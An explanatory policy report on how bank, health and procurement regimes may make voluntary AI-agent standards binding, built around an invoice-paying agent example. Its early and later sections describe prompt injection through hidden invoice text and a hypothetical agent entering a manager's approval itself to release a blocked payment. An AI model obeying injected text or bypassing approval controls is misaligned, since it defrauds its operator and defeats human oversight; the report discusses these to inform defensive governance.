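# How sectoral compliance regimes may become the de facto rulebook for AI agent safety

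## AI agents, technical standards and sector regulators

A sectoral compliance regime is the set of rules, examinations and purchasing conditions that public authorities apply to firms in one line of business, such as banking, medicine or selling software to government. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act in an environment in pursuit of a goal someone has given it. Standards bodies and government institutes are now writing technical documents on how to build and run agents safely. Most of these documents are voluntary, but the authorities that banks, hospitals and government suppliers answer to can make them close to obligatory. If enough authorities do so, the working rules for agents may come from bank examiners, device reviewers and procurement officers, without any legislature passing a detailed law on agents.

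### What an agent does, and how it does harm

An accounts department that receives suppliers' invoices by email could use a chatbot or an AI agent to help pay them. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an invoice and asks how much is due. The chatbot replies with text, and the clerk logs in to the bank and pays. An agent has access to the mailbox, the purchase ledger and the bank's payment interface. Its language model chooses a step, such as opening the new message, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop continues through finding the matching purchase order, comparing the amounts, entering the bill and starting the payment. It ends when the payment is sent or the software hands the case to a person.

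*AI agents in clinical practice* makes the same distinction between older AI tools, which gave users information such as a list of clinic contacts, and agents, which can also call the clinics and check the user's calendar for a free slot. According to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, traditional automation runs fixed logic on structured inputs, while an agent can handle unstructured data and novel situations. An agent can therefore process an invoice in a layout that no programmer foresaw, but for the same reason nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Agents are also running for longer. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, described agents that work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop.

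The most obvious way the invoice agent can do harm is by making a mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point or paying the same bill twice because the supplier sent a reminder. A chatbot makes such mistakes too, but the clerk has a chance to notice them before any money moves.

Attackers can also manipulate an agent through the text it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice that includes an instruction to use a new bank account for the supplier, written in tiny white text that a person would not see. The model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as its legitimate ones and may act on it.

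Excessive access mostly makes other failures worse rather than doing damage by itself. Suppose an agent only needs to prepare payments, but the company has given it a login that can also release them and edit supplier records. If the agent misreads an invoice, the company can lose money, whereas with narrower access the mistake would stay in a draft that someone could correct.

Finally, an agent may take an action that nobody told it to take. For example, if a payment is blocked because it lacks a manager's approval, an agent with the necessary access might enter the approval itself. The agent is pursuing the goal it was given, but in a way its owner would have forbidden if they had thought of it. No attacker is involved, and the agent has not misread anything.

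### Standards, controls, audits and certificates

A voluntary standard is a published technical document that nobody has to follow unless a law, regulator, buyer or contract requires it. Many of its requirements are controls, which are specific safeguards that an assessor can check. For the invoice agent, one control might allow its login to prepare payments but not release them, and another might require a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details.

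An auditor compares what a firm does with what the text requires by checking settings, logs and records and talking to staff. The auditor may work for the firm, a customer or an outside body. Audits depend on records, and *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident of producing a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. A certificate is a document that an assessing body issues after a successful audit to attest that a named product or organisation met a named standard, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit.

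A sector regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the firms in one line of business. Depending on the sector, it can license them, inspect them, fine them or keep their products off the market. Government buyers have similar influence because they can refuse to buy, so "sector authority" here means either a regulator or a government buyer.

In *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Trump told federal departments to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term applies to AI generally, not only to machines cleverer than people. The law firm Wiley (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that SI includes the existing statutory definition of AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone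 amends them. Wiley also warned that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and corporate compliance programmes. That could be a nuisance for a firm trying to show that a document about AI satisfies a requirement about SI.

### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting sector regimes to supply the rulebook runs as follows.

1. **Deployment.** Firms and public bodies in regulated sectors are deploying AI agents.
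2. **No general statute.** No general statute sets detailed technical requirements for agents.
3. **Existing powers.** Sector authorities already have powers over the firms that use agents.
4. **Borrowing.** Those authorities need a technical text to apply to agents, and they borrow one that somebody else has written.
5. **Force.** Once an authority has borrowed a voluntary text, firms find that text hard to avoid.
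6. **Spread.** Suppliers build once, for their most demanding customers, so the text reaches customers whom no authority obliged.

Therefore, sector compliance regimes will set the de facto technical rules for AI agents.

The argument holds only if all six premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six are true would be only about one in four. The premises are surely not independent, and the consequences of one being false depend on which one it is. If borrowed texts never spread beyond the regulated sectors, there would still be binding rules for agents in banks and hospitals, but no general rulebook. If authorities never borrow texts at all, the argument fails entirely, though they might well regulate agents by other means.

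The conclusion is also only a prediction about where rules will come from. It doesn't establish that those rules will make agents safer, since a rule can bind every bank in a country without preventing any losses. It also leaves open who will write the rules and whose interests they will have in mind. Someone could accept all six premises and still think the outcome is bad for either reason.

### Are regulated sectors deploying agents?

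Financial firms already use AI agents, though mostly with limited autonomy. The most detailed figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms. The technology news site DIGIT reported the results in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

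In the same survey, most agents had little freedom to act on their own. While 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. Agents like the invoice agent are therefore still rare among the firms that regulators watch most closely. The two authorities present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part, which may well be keener on AI than others.

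Other surveys give different figures, partly because they measure different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including regulators and AI vendors, for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI. The consultancy KPMG found that 51% of banks were piloting agents in June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). The same article mentions a partnership between Goldman Sachs and the AI developer Anthropic on agents for transaction accounting and client vetting. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, documents live uses of generative and agentic AI in fraud detection, insurance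 and payments.

A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, seems to conflict with the British result. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, compared with 2% in the UK. The difference probably comes from how "autonomy" is defined. If the term covers any agent that acts within preset rules, nearly half of the British firms would qualify too. The broader definition is enough for the argument here, because an agent that follows preset rules can still misread an invoice or follow malicious instructions in one.

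Health care is further behind. In *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (2026), the consultants McHugh and Higley cite a December 2025 Microsoft study in which 3% of surveyed health system leaders were actively deploying agentic AI and about 75% were piloting or exploring it. Those figures are a year old. Since then, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*, Oracle Health added autonomous order creation to its clinical agent in February 2026, and in March the records company Epic announced a tool that lets any member of a health system's staff configure agents. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration was already using an agentic platform across its own offices. However, *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, which covers more than 200 studies, found relatively few systems that had been evaluated in real clinical settings.

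The evidence for government is indirect. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 US agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year, of which 445 were labelled "high-impact". The count does not separate agents from other AI, and nearly 60% of the projects whose stage was disclosed were still pilots or earlier. So the premise holds for finance, is becoming true in health care, and is plausible but unmeasured in government.

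### What would show the other premises false

A single law could refute the claim that no general statute serves as the rulebook for AI agent safety, but it would have to specify technical details such as what an agent must log, which permissions it may hold and what tests it must pass. A law that asks only for "appropriate" oversight or security leaves those details to others, as the EU's AI Act largely does. In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the institute's own output on agents as voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

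The safest of the six premises is that authorities have powers over the firms using agents. The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and are raising it with firms, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon interprets the Cambridge survey as confirming that the regulated firm is accountable, whatever its vendors say. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The premise would be false if a court ruled that such powers do not extend to a firm's software. It could also fail more slowly if the harm moves outside the regulated firms. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, on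 the future of AI in finance, forecasts that consumers will soon have agents acting on their behalf, and consumers hold no licence that a bank examiner could withdraw.

The argument looks weakest in its premise that regulators will borrow from outside standards. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of regulators and 69% of industry respondents ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority. Many authorities may also lack the experience to write it, given that 48% of the 130 surveyed were still exploring AI for their own use or not engaged with it at all. But a regulator can write its own guidance, as the FCA did in October 2026 with *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its own supervision and testing programmes. A regulator can also manage with very little guidance. The Mills Review sees no need to "rush to write rules" and prefers to hold firms to outcomes.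 The premise would be false if most authorities took either approach and outside standards had no influence on what examiners ask for.

Borrowed text has force if a firm that declines it and shows its safety another way wins fewer contracts, waits longer for approvals or has a harder time with examiners. Even explicit requirements can go unmet. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that US agencies had deployed lacked some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires. Authorities may also withdraw requirements. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, US health officials proposed in December 2025 that a software certification rule no longer require "model cards", which summarize how an AI model was built and tested.

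Sector requirements could spread to other customers if suppliers sell everyone the same product. Regulated firms buy much of their AI from a small number of outside suppliers. In the UK survey, third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models. Such a supplier might well find it cheaper to build one product for everyone than two separate ones. It might also sell banks a version with approval steps and full logs and sell everyone else a cheaper version without them, in which case the requirements would not spread beyond the sector. Vendors don't seem likely to add the safeguards unprompted; only 35% of them in the Cambridge survey gave priority to adversarial AI threats, compared with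 50% of industry respondents and 57% of regulators.

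## The standards being written for AI agents

A regulator that wants to borrow a technical text on AI agents can choose from several, but the most detailed are still drafts or plans. They cover four subjects: security against attackers, identity and access rights, management process, and the agent's own behaviour.

In the United States, most of the work comes from NIST, which has no power to regulate banks or hospitals. In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has three pillars. The first is support for industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that standards bodies can build on. The second is support for shared protocols, the message formats that let agents from different makers work with each other and with outside tools. Under this pillar, the National Science Foundation also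 funds work on the security of open-source projects. The third is research into how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security. NIST also invited people to register for sector-specific listening sessions, so it seems to have had particular industries in mind from the start.

The initiative is a programme of work and contains nothing an auditor could check. A regulator would have to adopt a document from the initiative or from NIST's older cybersecurity programmes.

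### Security against attackers

The obvious text to borrow is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, which auditors already know. It catalogues safeguards, called controls, against hostile attacks, human error, natural disasters and other threats. It covers every kind of information system, so nobody applies all of it. An organisation starts from a baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems of a given sensitivity, and adjusts it.

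A control overlay is a ready-made set of such adjustments for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. For example, SP 800-53 has a control on managing accounts, and an overlay for agents might add that every agent needs its own account and a named employee responsible for it.

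In August 2025, NIST published a plan called COSAiS, which proposed AI overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. More than a year later, neither agent overlay has reached a first draft, so authorities have none to cite. According to the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, only the predictive AI overlay has any posted text, an annotated outline from January 2026. The most recent change came on 20 October 2026, when the project was renamed COSIS to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

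The overlays will also have a limited purpose, since NIST intends them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, the traditional aims of computer security. They are better suited to stopping a fraudster from hijacking the invoice agent than to stopping the agent from paying the same bill twice, because in the second case nobody has stolen, falsified or blocked any information.

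NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), now in version 2.0, is shorter and more general than SP 800-53. It lists the results that a security programme should achieve, gives each one a code, and lets the organisation decide how to achieve them. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft released in December, gives guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI within this framework. Reactions were mixed. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Ruzzi argued that the AI in such systems sets some of the parameters itself, so people cannot control them as strictly as some of NIST's guidance assumes. A company that used one agent to read invoices and another to pay them might run into this problem.

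Two other texts describe attacks instead of listing controls. On 9 November NIST (2026) released the initial public draft of SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and mitigations for them, with a focus on agents. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the example of the invoice with an instruction in tiny white text, the attack happens while the agent is in use, the attacker's goal is to redirect a payment, and the attacker needs to be able to send an email but doesn't need access to the model.

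A taxonomy can make other rules more precise, even though it isn't binding. The draft includes an index of attacks on agents so that other documents can refer to a specific attack, and NIST wants it to inform later standards and practice guides. A bank regulator could then tell firms to test their agents against a named class of attack without defining that class.

The other list of attacks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, is already finished. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released it in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits hundreds of experts with shaping it. The first entry is agent goal hijack, which OWASP illustrates with incidents in which hidden prompts caused AI assistants to leak data unnoticed. Later entries include the misuse of tools and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. Developers can use the list as it stands,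 but an auditor would find it harder to use because someone still has to decide which controls adequately address each risk.

### Identity and access rights

Many of the controls a company might put on its invoice agent require its systems to distinguish the agent from the clerk. If the agent logs in with the clerk's password, the bank's records show that the clerk made the payment, and the company cannot give the agent fewer rights than the clerk has.

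NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this kind of credential sharing as one of several common bad habits. Companies give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who gets them, and often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. They grant agents broad access, although an agent may try many routes to its goal and use unexpected tools or data, for example by deleting a whole dataset. They also run an agent under an employee's local user account, which lets the agent act as that employee.

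The same post warns against relying too heavily on human approval. An agent that constantly asks for permission trains people to click "allow" without reading, as the clerk soon would if every invoice required forty approvals. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login requests until they approve one.

NIST's proposed remedy is mostly to apply standards that already exist. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a draft plan for a NIST project on the subject. They list the standards they are considering, including:

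- **SPIFFE**, which gives a running piece of software a cryptographic identity, so that other systems can check which program they are dealing with.
- **OAuth**, which issues access tokens. The clerk can grant the agent a token for certain actions without handing over a password.
- **SCIM**, which automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts, so that a retired agent doesn't keep its access.
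- **Next Generation Access Control**, which decides each request by looking at attributes of the user, the object and the policy, and can therefore express narrow permissions.

Booth and colleagues also want to link each agent to the person it acts for, log its actions under its own identity, and track where its prompts and data came from. For the invoice agent, such a log would show that the agent prepared the payment, which clerk delegated the task, and which email the bank details came from.

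The plan covers agents that a company runs inside its own systems. At least initially, it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It therefore covers a bank's invoice agent but not a customer's shopping agent that logs in to the bank's website. NIST concedes in its August post that the consumer case is harder, because a company has little control over such an agent and may not be able to tell it from a person.

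The project has not yet produced its promised practice guide, which would describe working examples built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products. Comments on the plan closed in April. Since then NIST has published the August post and a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to tokens generally. Industry has moved faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which includes core principles for agent identity, reached version 1.0 in March.

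Regulators could probably borrow standards on identity more easily than on any other subject. The underlying standards are widely used, vendors already build products on them, and an assessor can check most of the results in settings and logs.

### Management process

A management standard sets requirements for how an organisation is run and leaves the technical details of its products to the organisation. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, which makes it convenient for regulators or buyers who want to ask for a certificate.

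ISO/IEC 42001 applies to all kinds of AI and has no separate requirements for agents. A company could meet it by assessing the invoice agent's risks, recording who is responsible for them and reviewing the assessment every year. The standard would not specify whether the agent's login may release payments.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more specific to agents. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It has four parts: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping end users act responsibly. For the invoice agent, limiting risks beforehand could mean restricting it to known suppliers and small amounts. IMDA wants meaningful human oversight but accepts that people cannot continuously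 watch every agent workflow once there are many, which fits NIST's warning about approval fatigue.

The Singaporean text is useful to sector authorities because it is written for the firms they supervise. But it offers only considerations and emerging good practice, so two firms could follow it in good faith and end up with very different safeguards.

### The agent's own behaviour

None of the texts so far offers much guidance on an agent that exceeds its instructions without having been attacked. The main text on that problem is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

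NIST, NSA and CISA introduce the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), a trade press report on the practices, calls such agents "rogue".

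The definition covers only some of the invoice agent's possible failures. If the agent enters a manager's approval itself to get a blocked payment through, that is a control incident, and the agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If it tries this but fails because the payment software is down, that could count as a near-miss, which the agencies also want organisations to track. If it pays a fraudster because of hidden text in an invoice, the agencies regard the action as instructed, so the main cause is an ordinary attack. A misplaced decimal point would usually not count either, because the agent has made an error without overriding anyone's control.

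There are ten practices, in five stages:

| Stage | What the agencies ask organisations to do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work |
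| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially when the models are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). They add that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. A hospital or a bank would have to decide for itself which parts make sense for an agent that books appointments or pays bills.

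Some supporting material is also missing. The agencies leave a common scale for incident severity to future work. NIST still needs to update SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, for AI, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists that update as future work.

Behaviour gets the least coverage of the four subjects. It has one main text, which mostly concerns what the agent can reach, who is watching it and how to stop it. These controls are sensible and would limit the damage from nearly any failure, but they don't set a standard for how the agent itself should act. None of the texts described here appears to set a test that an agent must pass before a company lets it handle payments, or to limit how often it may exceed its instructions. Ordinary mistakes get even less coverage because they are neither attacks nor control incidents, although they are the most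 obvious way for an invoice agent to lose money.

One reason may be that the methods are new. In a January request for comments on agent security, quoted in the Federal Register (2026), NIST distinguished familiar measures that organisations were already applying to agents, such as least privilege, from novel ones, such as instruction hierarchies. An instruction hierarchy trains a model to give its operator's instructions priority over text it encounters while working. Standards writers have decades of experience with access rights, but far less evidence on how reliably a model follows an instruction hierarchy.

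### How a tag carries a new requirement into an old audit

Even unfinished and voluntary texts can affect firms quickly if they connect to something auditors already check. The October practices do this by citing the CSF. The first technical measure is to limit an agent's access to what its intended tasks require (the principle of least privilege), and it ends with the tag PR.AA-05. The tag refers to the fifth outcome in the category on identity, authentication and access control, which is part of the framework's "Protect" function. To achieve that outcome, an organisation has to define access permissions in a policy, enforce and review them, and apply least privilege and separation of duties.

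Suppose auditors already check the company with the invoice agent against the CSF every year, perhaps because a large customer's contract requires it. For PR.AA-05, they ask for the access policy and a list of accounts with their permissions. They pick some accounts, compare each account's permissions with what its holder needs for the job, and look for records that a manager has reviewed the list. So far, all the accounts have belonged to employees and conventional software.

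When the company installs the agent, it follows the tag and adds the agent's account to the same list. The agent needs to read the mailbox and the purchase orders, enter bills and prepare payments. Its login can also release payments and edit supplier records, but nobody at the company can explain why it needs those permissions. The auditors record a finding, the company removes both permissions, and the auditors confirm the change on their next visit. The company has adopted a requirement for AI agents through its existing policy, list and audit, without a new law or a change to the customer's contract.

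The tag is a cross-reference in a voluntary document and has no legal effect of its own. The auditors could arguably have reached the same finding without it. NIST maps the outcomes in the CSF to controls in SP 800-53, and PR.AA-05 maps to a least-privilege control called AC-6. That control already covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", and the invoice agent is such a process. The tag adds a public statement by three federal agencies that the old requirement includes agents, which makes the finding harder to dispute and saves each auditor from working out the connection alone.

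AC-6 requires the company to grant only necessary access, but the COSIS overlay for single agents, which one would expect to explain what that means for an agent, is missing. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. For example, the invoice agent might one day receive a bill in a foreign currency and need an exchange rate service. The company could grant broad access in advance and argue that all of it may prove necessary, or grant narrow access and accept that the agent will sometimes get stuck. An auditor could reasonably accept either choice under PR.AA-05, even though the two carry very different risks.

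Other measures in the October practices have no such route into an existing audit. Of the ten technical measures under the first practice, eight have CSF tags. One of the other two, a policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, has a reference to NIST's incident guide instead. The other, giving agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits, has no reference. For the invoice agent, those instructions would include never entering an approval on a manager's behalf. The company would have to add a line for this to its own checklist, and the auditors would have to decide what evidence to accept.

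## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A cross-reference like PR.AA-05 can change what auditors ask for, but only at a company whose auditors already work from that framework. The standard reaches other firms only if someone with power over them uses it. There are six common ways to do this, and some make the standard much harder to avoid than others.

### The six routes

As an example, take an invented Payment Agent Standard, under which an AI agent may prepare payments but never release them.

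A regulator can make a standard part of the law by citing it in a regulation, which is called **incorporation by reference**. If the standard bars AI agents from releasing payments, any firm the regulation covers then breaks the law if its agent releases one. In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) requires the regulation to name the edition of the standard and state that the document is a requirement.

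**Recognition** is a regulator's formal decision that firms may use the standard to satisfy an existing legal requirement, such as a rule that payment software be "adequately secure". A firm can then declare that it meets the standard, or it can take a different approach, such as letting its agent release small payments, and submit its own evidence that this is secure enough. An archived FDA policy describes such a system for medical devices, and the EU's presumption of conformity has a similar effect.

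A **procurement condition** is a requirement for selling to a particular buyer. A government department might refuse to buy any invoice agent that doesn't meet the standard, much as US agencies rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme for assessing the security of cloud services. A vendor that doesn't want to meet the condition can still sell to other buyers.

**Supervisory guidance** is a regulator's non-binding statement of what its examiners check or consider sound practice. If the guidance cites the standard, an examiner will probably ask why a bank's agent can release payments. The bank might answer that it caps each payment at $50 and has an employee check the payments every evening, and the examiner might accept this.

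A **safe harbour** is a legal provision that reduces liability for firms that follow a named standard. Like recognition, it rewards conformity. Recognition matters when a firm is trying to satisfy a regulator, while a safe harbour usually matters later, when the firm is defending itself in court after something has gone wrong.

In a **private contract**, a supplier agrees with a customer to meet the standard. A bank might require this because its regulator holds it responsible for the supplier's software, in which case the bank is passing its own obligations on to the supplier (a flow-down). Government purchases also end in contracts, but a procurement condition limits who can compete for them.

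| Route | Whom does it bind? | What if a firm does something else? | Who must prove adequacy? | What happens when the standard changes? | Can a court review the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Every firm the regulation covers | It breaks the law and may face a penalty | The agency must justify the regulation; firms must then meet the standard | The cited edition stays in force until the agency amends the regulation | Yes, as part of the regulation |
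| Recognition | Nobody | It must satisfy the legal requirement with other evidence | The firm, though the standard makes this easier | The regulator decides whether to recognise the new edition | In principle, but a firm with another way to comply has little to challenge |
| Procurement condition | Firms that want to sell to that buyer | It loses the sale | The bidder | The buyer picks an edition for each purchase | Usually, if a bidder protests, but buyers have wide discretion |
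| Supervisory guidance | Nobody, formally | It has to convince the examiners | In practice, the firm | The regulator can reissue the guidance without making a new rule | Generally only if the guidance binds in practice |
| Safe harbour | Nobody | It loses the defence but isn't automatically liable | The defendant | The statute decides | A court decides whether the firm conformed, but rarely questions the legislature's choice of standard |
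| Private contract | The parties | It may owe damages or lose the contract | Usually the supplier | The contract decides | A court can enforce the term, but won't normally ask whether the standard is any good |

Incorporation by reference covers only the approved edition of a text. This limit is especially important for AI agents because most of the relevant texts are still drafts. If a US bank regulator incorporated the first edition of NIST's overlay for single agents and NIST fixed a serious gap in it a year later, the old edition would remain the legal requirement until the regulator published a notice and amended its regulation.

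### Why US agencies borrow standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires U.S. federal agencies to carry out their policies using technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. An agency can decline if this would be inconsistent with law or "otherwise impractical", but its head must then explain the decision to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act's definition of technical standards includes "related management systems practices", so a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 could qualify.

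The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) sets out how agencies should apply the Act. A voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and seek general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. Agencies can use a standard by citing it in a regulation or in purchasing terms. Under the Circular, agencies choosing a standard should consider whether other agencies already use it for a similar purpose, so a standard that one regulator uses has an advantage with others.

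The duty is weaker than it sounds because a standard counts as "impractical" if it would merely be less useful than another one, and each agency decides this for itself. The Circular also does not cover independent regulatory commissions to the extent that other statutes govern their use of standards.

The policy is also a poor fit for the current texts on agents. NIST takes comments on its drafts but decides what goes into them, so its overlays and incident practices don't seem to be voluntary consensus standards. ISO/IEC 42001 fits that definition much better, but it has no separate requirements for agents, so a regulator that strictly followed the preference for consensus standards would adopt a text without them. However, the Circular lets agencies use other standards, including government ones, when no suitable consensus standard exists.

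The Circular's preference for performance standards, which specify a result and leave the method to the firm, raises a similar difficulty because regulators have few such standards for agents to choose from. A performance standard for the invoice agent might limit how much money it may misdirect per million dollars paid. The Payment Agent Standard is prescriptive, because it forbids a particular way of working whether or not money is misdirected. The 1995 Act and the Circular make it likely that agencies will look for a standard for agents to borrow, but they do little to determine which one.

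### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

Ohio has an older safe harbour for cybersecurity. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business sued over a data breach can defeat the claim by proving that it had, and complied with, a suitable written security programme. The programme must reasonably conform to a framework on the statute's list, which includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, FedRAMP's assessment framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. It must also suit the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a listed framework changes, businesses have a year to conform to the new version.

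The defence applies only to tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) alleging that poor security controls led to a breach of personal information. If hidden text in an invoice made the agent email employees' bank details to a fraudster, the company could try to use the defence. A claimant might reply that the agent had access to payroll files it never needed, contrary to the least-privilege control in SP 800-53. If the hidden text instead made the agent pay the fraudster, and no personal information leaked, the defence would not apply.

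The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), known as TRAIGA, took effect in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026). TRAIGA gives a defence to firms that comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI in general.

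The text of the Texas law is narrower than that. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the framework, or with another recognised AI risk framework

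In Texas, the NIST condition applies only to internal review, so a firm that discovers a violation by red-teaming can use the defence without following the profile. A firm that never discovers its violation can't use the defence, even if it follows the profile perfectly. The Cato Institute also reads the protection as requiring both the review and the compliance. Unlike Ohio, Texas gives firms no grace period after NIST revises the profile.

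Even without the NIST safe harbour, a defendant in Texas is well protected. The law presumes that it used reasonable care unless someone shows otherwise. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. But the prohibitions that apply to private companies mostly concern intentional conduct, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. An invoice agent that misplaces a decimal point, pays a fraudster or enters a manager's approval would not normally violate the Act. The safe harbour therefore gives a company almost no reason to make such an agent safer.

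A legislature can also take a safe harbour away, as Colorado did in May 2026. Under the state's 2024 AI Act, a company using AI for important decisions about people could demonstrate reasonable care through a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The state replaced the Act before it took effect. The new law drops both the duty to have a risk programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The law firm thinks losing the defences matters less than it appears, because the remaining duties are clearer. Still, a company that adopted NIST's framework only to satisfy Colorado no longer has that reason to keep it.

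Other safe harbours may turn out stronger. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect firms from product liability suits if they follow outside standards. But a safe harbour doesn't need an outside standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) describes a Utah defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots that is based on the supplier's own documentation and safeguards policy.

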